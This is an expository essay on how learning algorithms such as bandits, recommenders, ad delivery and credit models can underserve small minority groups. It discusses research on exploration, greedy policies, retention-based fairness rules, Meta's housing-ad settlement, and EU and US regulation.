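Members of a smaller group are more likely to be harmed even if Google needs the same number of views to reject an ad for each group, and so harms the same number of people in each. Lambrecht and Tucker give an example much like the one above, in which 100 trials reach a third of a group of 300 but only 3% of a group of 3,000. They cite legal scholars who judge fairness by each member's chance of being affected, and by that standard the smaller group fares much worse.

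However, their data don't show that the ad appeared beside a larger share of Black-name searches during the six weeks. Dividing the second row of the table by the first gives a higher rate for white names, at 6.8 appearances per 1,000 monthly searches against 2.8 for Black names, though these ratios are rough because Google reports search volumes only in broad ranges. The eligibility finding concerns which ads could still appear at the end, and some of those ads had never appeared, since 108 campaigns for Black names and 16 for white names received no views. Without those campaigns, the gap in eligibility is 19% against 11%.

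In a second experiment, Lambrecht and Tucker used an ad that could help people. It offered information about employment discrimination to people who searched for "discrimination" together with the name of a religious group. After one day, Google had given low scores to the campaigns for "Jewish" and "Muslim", which had appeared 18 and 20 times, and stopped treating them as eligible. Most campaigns for other groups had appeared no more than twice and stayed eligible. Slow learning can therefore also keep a useful ad eligible. The speed of learning depends on how often people search for a group rather than on the group's size, since Protestants are numerous but their campaign had no views. Twenty views are also very few for judging an ad, because an ad with a true click rate of 5% has a 36% chance of getting no clicks in 20 views.

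The experiments provide good evidence that Google learns more slowly about rarer searches. They are weaker evidence about why Sweeney saw more background-check ads beside Black names, since advertisers may have targeted those names deliberately. Either slower learning or deliberate targeting could explain why companies that sell public records averaged 18% of the available ad views for Black names in the 2019 data and 10% for white names. The study also doesn't measure harm to users, and the ads may harm people who never see them, such as someone whose name an employer searches.

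Lambrecht and Tucker suggest that platforms consider pooling data across groups. Pooling suits their own case well, because the ads were identical and the click rates were almost equal. The 865 campaigns produced about 44,000 views, which, if pooled, would have been enough for Google to judge the ad quickly for every name.

### How a majority can make learning worse

More data from other people doesn't always help. Raghavan and colleagues define a *group externality* as the change in the minority's regret when the same algorithm serves it alongside the majority rather than alone. They show that the majority's presence can harm the minority even when both groups want the same thing.

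Their example is an app that gives driving directions. Everyone is going to the same place and must cross one of two bridges, but not everyone has a choice:

| Starting point | Group | Share of all drivers | Bridges they can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Majority | 95% | Top |
| B | Minority | 0.25% | Top or bottom |
| C | Minority | 4.75% | Bottom |

Only drivers from B can receive bad directions. The app knows where each driver starts but not which bridge is better. One bridge has an average reward of 1/2 and the other has $1/2 - 1/\sqrt{T}$, where $T$ is the total number of trips. If the reward is 1 for arriving on time and $T$ is a million, drivers arrive on time in 50% of trips over the better bridge and 49.9% over the worse one.

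The app uses LinUCB, a version of the upper confidence bound rule for options described by features. The smallest uncertainty bonus for a bridge for which the proof holds is $2\sqrt{\log T / n}$, where $n$ is the number of trips over the bridge. After a million trips, about 950,000 drivers have crossed the top bridge and at most 50,000 the bottom one, so the bonuses are 0.008 and 0.033. The difference is about 25 times the true gap between the bridges, so LinUCB sends drivers from B over the bottom bridge because it has less data there.

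If the top bridge is better, this is a mistake, and the minority's regret is on the order of $\sqrt{T}$. If the app had served only the minority, most trips would have started at C and crossed the bottom bridge. The top bridge would then have had the larger bonus, and LinUCB would soon have sent nearly every driver from B over the better bridge. The minority's regret would have stayed below a constant, however large $T$ was.

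If the bottom bridge is better, the majority's presence helps drivers from B instead of hurting them. LinUCB correctly sends them over the bottom bridge when the majority is present, but wrongly sends them over the top bridge when it is absent. In both cases it steers them towards the bridge with less traffic, which is the better one only by luck.

Raghavan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do well in both cases, because the two cases produce almost the same data. Even after a million trips, the measured difference between the bridges has a standard error of about 0.002, twice the true gap. If each bridge is equally likely to be the better one, every algorithm has an expected minority regret of at least the order of $\sqrt{T}$. So no algorithm can always come close to the better of LinUCB's results with and without the majority.

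The theorem doesn't show that majorities usually harm minorities, and the harm in this example is tiny. About 2,500 of the million drivers start at B, and each one's chance of arriving late rises by 0.001, for a total of 2.5 extra late arrivals. With 100 million trips the total rises to 25, but the increase for each affected driver is only a tenth as large because the gap between the bridges has to shrink as $T$ grows.

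### Whether the harm disappears in the long run

Baek and Farias call the example "somewhat pathological" because it uses a different pair of bridges for every time horizon. They then fix the bridges and let the number of trips grow without limit. Drivers from A and C have no choice of bridge, so they keep supplying data on both bridges without making anyone worse off. Eventually the bonuses shrink below the true gap between the bridges, and drivers from B get the right directions. In this limit the majority can only help the minority. If the bottom bridge is better, a minority on its own has to keep checking the top one occasionally, which the majority's trips would make unnecessary.

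They accept that the majority can harm the minority in the early time steps. How long that lasts depends on the gap. Suppose the app handles 10,000 trips a day, the top bridge is better, and the bonus is $2\sqrt{\log t / n}$ after $t$ trips. Ignoring luck, these are the results for two fixed gaps:

| Gap between the bridges | Trips before LinUCB corrects itself | Time | Extra late arrivals for drivers from B |
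|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 235,000 | 23 days | 29 |
| 1 percentage point | 7.5 million | 2 years | 188 |

In both rows, a driver who gives up on the app in the second week gets the wrong directions every time. Baek and Farias's measure gives this early harm no weight, because it divides regret by $\log T$ and takes the limit as $T$ goes to infinity. Any fixed amount of early harm, whether 29 late arrivals or 29,000, shrinks to zero in that limit.

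The reply does show that the majority's presence can't keep adding substantially to the minority's regret forever. This matters for a service with stable options and loyal users, but it does little for people who may leave early. Their departure would also undermine the argument, because both papers assume that each group keeps arriving at the same rate whatever the algorithm does. If poor directions drive away the minority, data on the bottom bridge arrive more slowly and the mistake lasts longer.

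The long run isn't necessarily fair either. Baek and Farias prove that policies with the lowest total regret can leave one group with no benefit from the others' data. An operator can learn more from simulating its own traffic over the length of a typical user's stay than from either limit.

### Letting varied users do the exploring

Raghavan and colleagues prove that when the data is varied enough, a greedy policy serves the minority almost as well as any algorithm could. In that case, deliberate exploration may be unnecessary.

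In their model, a list of $d$ numerical features describes each option for each user, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those features. The weights are unknown but the same for everyone. The features also vary at random from one visit to the next, with a standard deviation of at least $\rho$ in every direction. The greedy policy always picks the option that looks best, but this variation keeps changing which option that is, so the policy explores anyway and its choices reveal information about all the weights.

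The proof shows that these data can be used to simulate the data another algorithm would have collected. Suppose the other algorithm would have tried an option whose features lie halfway between those of two options the greedy policy has shown. The average of the two observed rewards, plus a little artificial noise, has the same distribution as the reward the other algorithm would have seen. With enough variation, the data from a batch of greedy choices can simulate the reward of any option in this way.

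The resulting guarantee is

$$R^{\text{min}}_{\text{greedy}}(T) \le Y \cdot R_{\min}(T) + \tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\rho^2}\right).$$

The left side is the minority's regret under the greedy policy when it serves everyone. On the right, $R_{\min}(T)$ is the minority's regret under any other algorithm, taken as the lower of its regrets in two runs, one with the majority and one without. $Y$, the number of visits between policy updates, must be at least $1/\rho^2$ times a factor that grows slowly with $T$ and $d$. The notation $\tilde{O}$ omits constants and logarithms.

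The impossibility result doesn't apply here, because in the bridge example each trip reveals something about only one bridge. But "almost as well" can still allow a large gap. The theorem requires $\rho$ to be no more than $1/\sqrt{d}$, so with 100 features the factor $1/\rho^2$ is at least 100. Making the variation $\rho$ ten times smaller makes the factor a hundred times larger. The guarantee also averages over the platform's prior beliefs about the weights, so it doesn't protect a minority in every individual case.

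*Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2020) relaxed one condition on total regret. The random variation may affect all the options in a visit at once, but it must still be independent from one visit to the next and from one feature to another.

### Whether a small, distinctive group is varied enough

These conditions suit a minority that differs from the majority in degree. Suppose its members prefer shorter videos, and both groups watch videos of many lengths. The majority's choices then help the platform learn how length affects enjoyment, so the minority benefits without supplying all the trials.

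They don't suit a minority with a need that nobody else has. If only its members read a certain language, the majority's clicks provide no information about the quality of translations into that language. A person's native language also doesn't vary at random between visits, so $\rho$ is zero in that direction and the guarantee is vacuous. A catalogue that offers the minority many translations of varying quality could supply some of the missing variation, but small groups often have few items made for them.

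Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, state a condition that an operator can check by hand. They let each option have its own weights and prove that with two options a greedy policy keeps regret near the best possible rate if the users' features $X$ satisfy

$$\lambda_{\min}\Bigl(\mathbb{E}\bigl[XX^\top\,\mathbf{1}\{X^\top u \ge 0\}\bigr]\Bigr) \ge \lambda_0 > 0 \quad \text{for every direction } u.$$

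Whichever linear rule the operator uses to split users into two groups, the users in each group must still vary in every direction. The smallest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\min}$, measures the variation in the direction where they vary least.

A simple group label violates this condition. Suppose one feature equals 1 for minority users and 0 for everyone else, and users are split by that feature. The feature is always 0 on the non-minority side, so the smallest eigenvalue there is zero, however large the minority is. A greedy policy might still succeed, but the theorem no longer guarantees it.

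According to *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit* (2018), when each option has its own weights, the greedy policy needs a "warm start", meaning a few observations of every option, even if features vary at random. If a minority has its own tastes, some of those observations would have to come from minority users, who would again be the ones trying out the options.

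Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, explain more generally when greedy policies get stuck. They define a *decoy* as an alternative set of reward rates under which a wrong policy would be the best one, and which matches the true rates on everything that policy would observe. In the learning trap described earlier, the decoy gives item B a click rate of 10% instead of its true 60%. The platform shows the minority only item A, so the 30% click rate it keeps seeing is consistent with both.

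If the platform knew that the two rates had to add up to 90%, a rate of 30% for item A would show that item B was better, and there would be no decoy. Slivkins and colleagues prove that for any finite set of possible reward rates, a greedy policy reliably succeeds if and only if there is no decoy. Any sensible algorithm would also succeed in that case. When there is a decoy, the greedy policy has some chance, possibly very small, of getting stuck forever.

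Even when the greedy policy works, its guarantee is weaker if one type of user is rare. Their upper limit on regret is inversely proportional to the probability of the rarest type, so the limit is ten times higher if that type makes up 1% of visits instead of 10%. They conclude that the greedy policy seems to need both varied users and a formula, such as a weighted sum, that lets the platform apply what it learns from one user to another. If the platform can assume only that similar users like similar things, the greedy policy fails in almost all cases.

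In tests described by Bastani and colleagues, the greedy policy beat a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of 524 public datasets. But those tests measured total regret, to which a small group contributes little, so a policy could do well on them while serving the minority poorly.

Bastani and colleagues propose a compromise called Greedy-First. It starts with a greedy policy, tests whether its estimates are improving as fast as they should, and explores only if they aren't. The test detects when an option hasn't reached a sufficiently varied set of users. The operator can then try the option on randomly chosen people or drop it.

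An operator who uses this method would need to check the variation in the minority's direction as well as the overall volume of data. Suppose a platform has shown an item 10,000 times, but only five times to minority users. With a constant and a group label as the two features, the sum of $XX^\top$ over all showings is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 10{,}000 & 5 \\ 5 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its smallest eigenvalue is about 5. The platform knows the item's overall click rate to within about one percentage point, but for the minority it is still relying on five people.

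## Deciding whether a guarantee is needed while the system is learning

An operator who worries about minority users can track how they fare and step in when something goes wrong. A fairness guarantee is a stronger commitment because the operator must keep it even when that costs money. Whether it is worthwhile depends mostly on how many people would leave without it and how it affects everyone else.

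### The case for a guarantee

Users who leave while the system is learning may not come back. Suppose a platform serves 10,000 minority users badly for six months and perfectly from then on. If the bad service raises the share who leave each month from 5% to 10%, about 5,300 remain after six months instead of 7,350. A guarantee that applied only in the long run would not help the roughly 2,000 people who left because of the bad service.

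Tests before launch don't cover what the system learns later. In a simulation by Hashimoto and colleagues, the collapse came only after about 300 rounds of retraining. One of Amazon's weekly models for Alexa did worse than the model before it.

Repairs also become harder to test as people leave. A test needs about 29,500 group members to distinguish 10% attrition from 11%, so a group of 30,000 is just large enough. If a tenth of them leave, the remaining 27,000 are too few for the operator to check whether a repair reduced attrition from 11% to 10%.

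Neglecting minority groups may also damage a platform's reputation or lead to lawsuits. These consequences are harder to predict, and they depend on what rivals offer, who complains and which laws apply.

### The case against

A platform that earns money by keeping users already has a reason to serve them well. If it measures retention over a long enough period, a minority user who stays counts as much as anyone else, and a guarantee may require only what the platform would have done anyway.

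This argument is weaker for harms that the operator can't see, because self-interest protects a group only from harms the operator measures. For example, the operator can't see the loss when a greedy policy drops a good item after a few unlucky trials.

A guarantee can also make service worse for others. It may slow learning, as Joseph and colleagues proved for providers, or force groups with different needs to accept the same compromise.

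Finally, a profit-maximising firm may rationally accept losing a small group of users. Suppose better speech recognition would keep 5,000 speakers of a dialect for an extra 13 months each, and each earns the platform $1 a month. The improvement is worth $65,000, which may not cover one engineer's salary for a year. A guarantee would oblige the firm to pay for it anyway. The firm therefore has a reason to avoid a guarantee, which is why others have reason not to rely on its self-interest to protect the group.

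### A break-even calculation

A hypothetical platform has 100,000 minority users and 900,000 others. It earns the same margin from each user every month and doesn't discount future income. If a share $r$ of users stays from each month to the next, a user stays $1/(1-r)$ months on average.

Suppose a guarantee raises monthly retention in the minority from 0.95 to 0.97. The expected stay rises from 20 months to 33.3, which adds 1.33 million user-months. The others start with a retention rate of 0.970, and the result depends on how far it falls:

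| Retention of the others | Expected stay | User-months lost | Net effect of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.970 | 33.3 months | 0 | +1.33 million |
| 0.969 | 32.3 months | 0.97 million | +0.37 million |
| 0.968 | 31.3 months | 1.88 million | −0.54 million |

The guarantee stops being worthwhile when everyone else's retention falls to about 0.9686. A drop of only 0.14 percentage points for them therefore offsets a gain of two points for the minority.

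The guarantee's reduction in minority attrition is also much easier to detect than the increase in attrition among other users. In a one-month test, an operator needs about 1,500 minority users in each arm to tell 5% attrition from 3%, but about 240,000 other users in each arm to tell 3% from 3.14%. This platform has enough users to detect both changes, but a platform a tenth of its size could easily confirm that the guarantee helps the minority and still be unable to tell whether it causes more users to leave than to stay.

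Whether the guarantee is worthwhile also depends on the time horizon. At a retention rate of 0.968, it adds about 101,000 minority user-months in the first year and loses about 97,000 among other users, for a small net gain. The losses come later than the gains because the other users would have stayed longer.

New arrivals can reverse the answer again. If both groups were steady in size before the change, 5,000 minority users and 27,000 others must have been joining each month to replace those who left. With the same arrivals and a retention rate of 0.968 for the others, the minority eventually grows by about 67,000 users and the others shrink by about 56,000. The guarantee then increases the total number of users, because the minority makes up 10% of current users but 16% of new ones. A platform that is still recruiting therefore has more to gain from the guarantee than one that only wants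 to keep its current users.

Other changes make the guarantee less profitable. If minority users earn the platform half as much as others, the guarantee loses money even at 0.969. If 20,000 of the million users are in the minority, the others' attrition can rise by only 0.025 points before the guarantee starts to lose money.

The calculation leaves out network effects. Someone who leaves a messaging app makes it less useful to their friends, so the first departures from a close-knit minority could do much more harm than the table indicates. The calculation also assumes that an extra month for one user fully makes up for a month that another user loses. Anyone who believes that a platform owes every group decent service would reject that trade, and the law may forbid it.

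### What a guarantee costs everyone else

The break-even point is so sensitive to the effect on other users that the operator needs evidence of how large that effect is. It can be close to zero when bias hides good options. *Fairness Dynamics in Digital Economy Platforms with Biased Ratings* (Smit and Santos, 2026) models a platform where customers choose among service providers, half of whom belong to a marginalised group. Providers can work hard or cut corners, and each job replaces the provider's previous rating with "good" or "bad". The ratings are biased, so a marginalised provider who works hard sometimes gets a bad rating.

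Showing customers more well-rated providers gives them better service, but beyond a certain point it leaves marginalised providers with less work. The platform can avoid this trade-off by reserving some places in the search results for well-rated marginalised providers. With 20 places and fairly cautious customers, the best number to reserve was 3 when 15% of hard-working marginalised providers got a bad rating, and 9 when 50% did. Customers noticed almost no difference, because the reserved places went to people who did good work.

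The exception was when bias was low and the platform reserved too many places. The other providers then appeared almost as often whether or not they worked hard, so fewer of them did. But the platform doesn't need to know the exact amount of bias. Even with a very rough estimate, reserving places gave a better worst-case outcome than reserving none.

These results don't show what happens to a small group that can leave. The main simulations had 20 providers in each group, and the total never changed. Smit and Santos also assume that customers can't see which group a provider belongs to when they choose, which is untrue on many platforms.

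A guarantee that Meta applied to live advertising cost more. In June 2022 the company settled a lawsuit over housing ads with the US Justice Department. It agreed to build a system that compares the people who see an ad with the people who were eligible to see it. For each ad, the system calculates

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_g \left|E_g - D_g\right|,$$

where $E_g$ is group $g$'s share of the eligible audience, weighted by how many ads its members usually see, and $D_g$ is its share of the times this ad appeared. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience but men receive 40% of the views, the variance is 10%. While the ad runs, the system raises or lowers the bid for particular viewers to bring the two shares closer.

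The settlement required 80.1% of housing ads with 300 or more views to have a variance by estimated race of at most 10%. Guidehouse, the outside reviewer, calculated that Meta had reached 81.3%.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside. They bought each ad twice and labelled only one copy as a housing ad, which switched the system on for that copy. In all 18 pairs that measured race, variance was above 10% for the unlabelled copy and below 10% for the labelled one. But across all 36 pairs, the labelled ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average and cost 12.02% more per person reached. For a hair product ad that normally went mostly to Black women, the system reduced the number of viewers in both groups in four of six comparisons, an effect that economists and philosophers call *levelling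 down*.

The costs for ordinary housing ads may be lower. None of the test ads was for housing, and the researchers chose several because they expected Meta to deliver them unevenly. The two copies in each pair also went to different audiences, so they may have faced different competition from other advertisers. Still, the extra cost seems to come from Meta's design rather than the guarantee. An alternative that split the ad's budget reached more people in every group than Meta's system, and did so more cheaply.

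Imana and colleagues also found that a platform could satisfy the settlement without helping many people. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, showing an ad once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman gives a variance of zero by sex. And because the target counts ads rather than viewers, a platform could meet it while leaving out the largest ads. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. The study doesn't show that Meta used either loophole. An operator could avoid both by counting people.

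### Competition between platforms that learn

Exploration is riskier for a platform with rivals, because users who get worse service during a trial can switch to a competitor. *Competing Bandits* (Aridor, Mansour and colleagues, 2020) examines whether competition encourages platforms to explore well. It builds on a model from *Competing bandits* (Mansour, Slivkins and Wu, 2017), in which two firms face the same options and each learns only from its own users.

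If every user picks the firm that offers the better expected service, both firms should be greedy. Suppose the two firms behave identically until one plans a trial. The first user who might be in the trial expects slightly worse service from that firm and goes to the other. The exploring firm therefore gets no new data, so the next user has the same reason to avoid it, and it never recovers.

In a second version, users know only each firm's average result for its last 100 users. Aridor and colleagues simulated 2,000 users choosing between a firm that used Thompson sampling, which explores, and one that used a greedy rule. Each firm first served some users without competition. The table gives the exploring firm's market share:

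| How the ten options differ | 20 users without competition | 250 users | 500 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many very good and very bad options | 31% | 72% | 75% |
| Quality spread evenly over a moderate range | 44% | 52% | 58% |
| One good option, nine equally mediocre ones | 68% | 62% | 65% |

Exploring was a disadvantage in the first two rows when competition began early. In the first row, when each firm had only 20 users before competition, the market settled after an average of 68 users. In at least half of the runs, all 2,000 users chose the same firm. A firm that loses users learns less and falls further behind, which bandit researchers call a "death spiral". In the third row, no options were bad enough to put users off, so exploring was an advantage from the start.

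A little customer inertia helped the exploring firm. When 10% of users picked a firm at random, its share in the first row's setting was 43% after 2,000 users and 76% after 10,000, whereas without random users it stayed at about 30%. Having the market to itself for the first 200 users also helped a firm that explored. Exploring was then its best strategy, and a greedy newcomer won only 12% of later users.

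Less competition doesn't always lead to more exploration, because a monopolist that cares only about its number of users gains nothing from a better algorithm if they have nowhere else to go. Adding firms didn't help users either when every firm was greedy, and sometimes left them slightly worse off.

The model has no groups, so it can't show how competition affects a minority, but it does suggest why a platform closely matched with a rival might neglect one. Trials for a small group hurt the platform's reputation now, while the benefit arrives slowly because the group supplies little data. If a rule required both firms to explore equally, neither would lose users to the other by doing so. The model also suggests that a platform loses the least by exploring on users who can't easily leave. It could end up running most of its trials on the people with the fewest alternatives, and the harm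 would be hard to see because few of them would leave.

### Word of mouth

In Aridor and colleagues' model, users judge a firm by its average results. Real users may care more about how the firm treats people like them. *Algorithmic Discrimination in Service* (Ukanwa and Rust, 2020) simulates a city with 200 residents and four competing banks. Two banks use both an applicant's group and credit score to predict how profitable the applicant will be, and the other two ignore the group.

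Considering an applicant's group makes sense for a single loan because scores are unreliable. In one of the paper's examples, the two groups have average qualities of 723 and 640, and the bank predicts an applicant's quality by giving equal weight to their score and their group's average. If the bank needs a predicted quality of 660 to break even, an applicant from the first group needs a score of 597, while one from the second needs 680. So if two equally profitable applicants, one from each group, both score 650, only the one from the first group gets the loan.

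Applicants in the simulation prefer banks that are nearby and that have lent to people they know. In some runs they give more weight to members of their own group. Over 300 periods, the results were:

| | Banks that use group identity | Banks that ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per loan | $72.83 | $69.05 |
| Average cumulative profit | $240,966 | $255,438 |
| Share of all applicants | 47.6% | 52.4% |

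The banks that used group identity made better individual loans but lost applicants, and ended up with about 6% less profit. Their profit was lower only when there was both competition and word of mouth. A monopolist earned more by using group identity. When two banks with different policies competed without word of mouth, their profits didn't differ significantly.

The simulation is weaker evidence than it may seem that a small minority would be protected. The group with the lower average quality made up either 37% or 91% of the population, so its members had many acquaintances to warn. If a group makes up 5% of the population, most applicants will hear mainly from people the bank treated well.

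The policy doesn't carry over directly to recommendations either. Ignoring group identity stops a bank from using it to turn people away, but it may lead a recommender to show everyone what the majority likes. The finding that profit per transaction can rise while a firm is losing customers does carry over.

A single complaint can sometimes do what a small group's word of mouth can't. Ukanwa and Rust describe how the technology entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter in November 2019 that Apple's credit card had given him 20 times his wife's credit limit. Other users shared the posts more than 9,600 times, and New York's financial regulator opened an investigation. But Hansson had over 350,000 followers. A firm that relies on public complaints will hear first about people with large audiences, and underserved minorities may include few such people.

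### What the law requires during operation

In the European Union, the main duties come from the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022). Its rules on systemic risk cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). Article 34 requires these companies to assess the risks their services create, including risks from their algorithms, at least once a year and before deploying any functionality "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks.

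Companies must then take reasonable and effective measures against the risks they find. Article 35 lists measures that include "testing and adapting their algorithmic systems, including their recommender systems". Recital 94, which helps to interpret the Act, adds that companies should, where necessary, adjust recommenders to prevent or minimise biases that lead to discrimination against people in vulnerable situations.

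These duties apply while a system is running, and they don't exempt a recommender that is still learning. But they don't mention exploration or limit how badly a platform may serve a group. Annual assessments are also poorly suited to continuous learning, because a model that retrains every week could drift a long way between them, and it is doubtful whether each retraining counts as a new functionality.

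Enforcement is hard to judge from the outside. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026) criticises the European Board's first annual report for declining to assess whether platforms comply. But regulators have strong powers to investigate. According to the law firm Freshfields, they can demand an explanation of how a recommender works and how the company tests it. Recital 96 also mentions data on the accuracy and testing of such systems.

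In the United States, the most relevant idea is *disparate impact*, where a practice harms one group more than others even though nobody intended it to. Exploration could have this effect when a small group and a large one are subjected to the same number of trials. Federal agencies have recently pulled back from such cases. The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August 2026, as Berry reported in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026).

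The rules on lending are also changing. Two organisations sued in October over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's decision to remove or narrow three protections in the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). In August, seven agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged lenders to create special credit programmes for underserved communities (Volkova, *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*, 2026). Such programmes can work as exploration, because they give a lender repayment data on people it would otherwise have turned down.

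The Meta settlement came closest to a legal guarantee during learning, since it set numerical limits on ad delivery by an algorithm that keeps adjusting. It applied to one company's housing ads, and court oversight ran only until 27 June 2026. The civil penalty was $115,054, the maximum at the time according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, so the main burden was changing the system and submitting to regular reviews.

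Meta also said it would voluntarily apply the system to job and credit ads. When Imana and colleagues tested this with their hair product ad, Black users accounted for 60–65% of views with no label, 55–60% with a job or credit label, and 43–44% with the housing label. The voluntary version therefore changed the ad's audience much less than the housing version, which has legal targets.

Existing rules may apply to exploration even if none of them mentions it. Logs of who took part in each trial and how each group fared would help an operator answer a regulator's questions and spot problems before the regulator does.

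## Choosing what to equalise

An operator who decides a guarantee is worthwhile still has to choose what it should equalise. According to *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, a fairness rule keeps a group on the platform only if it equalises whatever makes people leave. An operator can follow a rule perfectly in every period and still lose a group if the rule equalises something the group's members don't care about.

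### Four parity rules

The paper models a platform that makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. The platform gives each applicant a score and approves those above a threshold, which can differ between groups. Some applicants are qualified and others aren't, and their scores overlap, so any threshold leads to some wrong decisions. In each period, the platform picks the thresholds that minimise the average error rate over its current users, subject to one of four rules:

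- *Same threshold*: both groups face the same cut-off.
- *Equal opportunity*: the platform approves the same share of unqualified people in each group. (The name more often refers to approving the same share of qualified people, but the analysis is much the same.)
- *Statistical parity*: the platform approves the same share of each group overall.
- *Equal loss*: the platform makes the same share of wrong decisions in each group.

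These rules can have very different effects even when users care only about accuracy. In the paper's main simulation, 60% of group A and 40% of group B are qualified, and the scores separate the qualified from the unqualified less well in group A. The retention rate is one minus the error rate. If 10,000 people join each group per period, the paper's equations give roughly these long-run results:

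| Rule | Error rate, A | Error rate, B | Users in A | Users in B | A's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 1.4% | 145,000 | 700,000 | 17% |
| Same threshold | 11.7% | 1.5% | 85,000 | 660,000 | 11% |
| Equal opportunity | 11.3% | 1.7% | 90,000 | 605,000 | 13% |
| Statistical parity | 20.6% | 1.4% | 50,000 | 700,000 | 6% |
| Equal loss | 6.9% | 6.9% | 145,000 | 145,000 | 50% |

(The paper prints two of the limits on group B's scores in the wrong order, which this calculation corrects.)

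Three of the rules leave group A smaller than it would be with no rule, and statistical parity leaves it smallest. The groups contain different shares of qualified people, so equalising approval rates forces the platform to make extra mistakes, and it makes nearly all of them in group A. In the paper's own runs, group B came to dominate under every rule except equal loss, even in some cases where more newcomers joined group A.

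### Why the gap grows in one direction

The paper traces this drift to a *monotonicity condition*, which holds if, when a group's share of users rises, the platform's next decision raises that group's retention rate and lowers the other's. Suppose the condition holds in every period, and both groups are growing at the start, with sizes proportional to their arrivals. The group with the higher retention rate in the first period then gains share in every later period, and the gap in retention keeps widening.

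The condition generally holds if the platform minimises the same thing that makes people leave. Suppose the platform's best thresholds give the two groups error rates of $a$ and $b$ when A's share is $s$, and $a'$ and $b'$ when A's share is $s'$, which is larger. Each pair was the best available at the time, so

$$s a + (1-s) b \le s a' + (1-s) b', \qquad s' a' + (1-s') b' \le s' a + (1-s') b.$$

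Adding these and simplifying gives $a' - a \le b' - b$. The two error rates can't both have fallen, because the platform would then have chosen the new thresholds earlier. For the same reason, they can't both have risen. If they changed at all, A's error rate fell and B's rose.

Under the same-threshold rule, the best shared threshold gives error rates of 8.8% for A and 2.8% for B when the groups are the same size. Group B loses fewer members, so the next threshold suits B slightly better, and the rates eventually reach 11.7% for A and 1.5% for B.

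The drift can stop before group A disappears, although some groups may vanish entirely according to the paper's abstract. With a steady flow of newcomers, A's share falls to zero only if B's members stop leaving altogether.

The gap can grow faster if decisions also change who the users are. For example, qualified members of group A may leave after repeated rejections, which makes the rest of the group look riskier. The paper proves that this speeds up the drift if the mix of users changes slowly enough.

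### Keeping proportions and keeping people

Equal loss prevents the drift because equal error rates produce equal retention, which keeps the groups in proportion to their arrivals. But in the table it does this purely by levelling down. The platform can't get A's error rate below 6.9%, so it moves B's threshold to raise B's error rate to match. Group A has 145,000 members with or without the rule, while group B loses about 555,000 members under it.

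Equal loss does help group A if both groups must share one threshold. Setting that threshold to equalise the error rates makes both about 7%, whereas A's error rate is 11.7% under the ordinary same-threshold rule. A's long-run size rises from 85,000 to about 140,000.

An operator therefore needs to look at how many people each group keeps as well as its share. Minimising the worst-served group's loss, as distributionally robust optimisation tries to do, is a safer way to keep as many of its members as possible than making all losses equal.

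For a recommender, the closest counterpart to equal loss is equal quality of service. Equal regret can be a poor substitute because regret doesn't measure the harm to a group whose available options are all bad.

### When accuracy isn't the reason

The researchers also simulated other reasons for leaving. When departures depended on the error rate among unqualified applicants, equal opportunity kept the groups closer to their arrival proportions than the other rules did. (The appendix calls this the false negative rate, but its formula is for the false positive rate, which is what equal opportunity equalises here.) When qualified and unqualified people each reacted to their own error rate, none of the four rules kept the groups in proportion. This is expected, because one threshold per group usually can't equalise two error rates at once.

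Another test used Adult, a public dataset for predicting whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, with groups defined by sex, race or nationality. The dataset doesn't record anyone leaving a service, so the researchers reused the assumed link between errors and departures and set arrivals equal across groups. The test adds realistic features to the simulation but doesn't provide evidence about why people leave.

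An operator that knows how its decisions affect arrivals and departures can derive a suitable rule. For each pair of thresholds, it calculates the sizes at which the groups would settle, then keeps the pairs for which the ratio of those sizes is closest to the ratio of potential newcomers.

In one version, decisions affect both the share of potential newcomers who join, $j_k$, and the retention rate, $\nu_k$. With $b_k$ potential newcomers per period, group $k$ settles at

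$$N_k = \frac{b_k\, j_k}{1-\nu_k},$$

so the rule is to equalise $j_k/(1-\nu_k)$. Suppose 80% of potential newcomers in the majority join, and 90% of its members stay each period. The ratio is then 8. If only 60% of potential newcomers in the minority join, its retention rate has to be 92.5% to give the same ratio. With equal retention, the minority would end up a quarter smaller relative to its number of potential newcomers.

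Operators rarely have such a model, and the paper leaves estimating one from real data to future work. Randomised tests could supply part of the model, for instance by showing whether people are more likely to stay if the platform makes fewer wrongful rejections or fewer wrongful approvals.

Even with a correct model, the method targets the sizes the groups eventually settle at. In the simulations, the groups were always out of proportion at first, even when the operator allowed only a small long-run deviation.

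### Fairness between the options

Other guarantees don't compare groups of users. Joseph and colleagues' rule, never to favour a worse option over a better one, protects providers. It applies to individuals, so a lender could approve very different shares of two populations as long as no applicant loses out to a less creditworthy one.

Under the rule, the number of rounds needed to learn depends on how rewards relate to people's features. If the chance of repayment is a weighted sum of the features, this number grows fairly slowly with the number of features. If people repay only when several unknown conditions all hold, it can grow exponentially.

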